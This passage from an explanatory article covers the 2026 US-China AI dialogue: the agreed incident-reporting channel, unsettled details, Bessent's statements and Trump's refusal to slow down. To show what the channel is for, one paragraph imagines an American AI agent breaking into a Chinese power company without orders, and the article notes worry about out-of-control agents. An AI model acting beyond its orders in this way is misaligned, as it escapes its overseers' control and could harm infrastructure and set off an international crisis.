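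AI became part of the formal agreement in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on the substance but give the new talks different names. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the White House's name doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

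| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Agreed, and in both governments' statements |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in principle, with no public start date |
| An exchange of views by November (White House) or in November (Beijing) | Agreed, but it is unclear whether it took place |
| Sharing methods for testing advanced models before release | Announced by Washington as something it expects |
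| Which incidents count, who runs the channel and what happens after an alert | Not settled in public |

Most of the detail comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Before the September summit, he said the two sides had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In November, he said Washington expected to exchange "best practices" for testing models and keeping humans in charge, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims and says the two sides were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen.

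EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as forthcoming on 17 November, the day before the leaders were due to meet. A meeting in Beijing on 12 November was a separate political dialogue that included party officials and think tanks.

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing before Beijing mistook the accident for an attack. Beijing would still have to believe the warning, and a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could help if the warning came too late.

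Neither agreement limits what the United States may do with a lead, and Trump has publicly rejected two of the larger offers. After the September summit he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and he did not want to open up American AI to China because "When you're leading, you don't open it up". He put the lead at a year or more, well above the four to eight months that most measurements suggest. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell what AI will do for it while its rival feels insecure. Trump's claim about the size of the lead could alarm Beijing in much the same way.

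Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi used his visit to call for AI that stays "always under human control". The two governments could discuss this, since neither would gain from an AI that nobody controls. But it doesn't address China's other fear, of an AI that Washington controls. On 16 November, two days before the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres.
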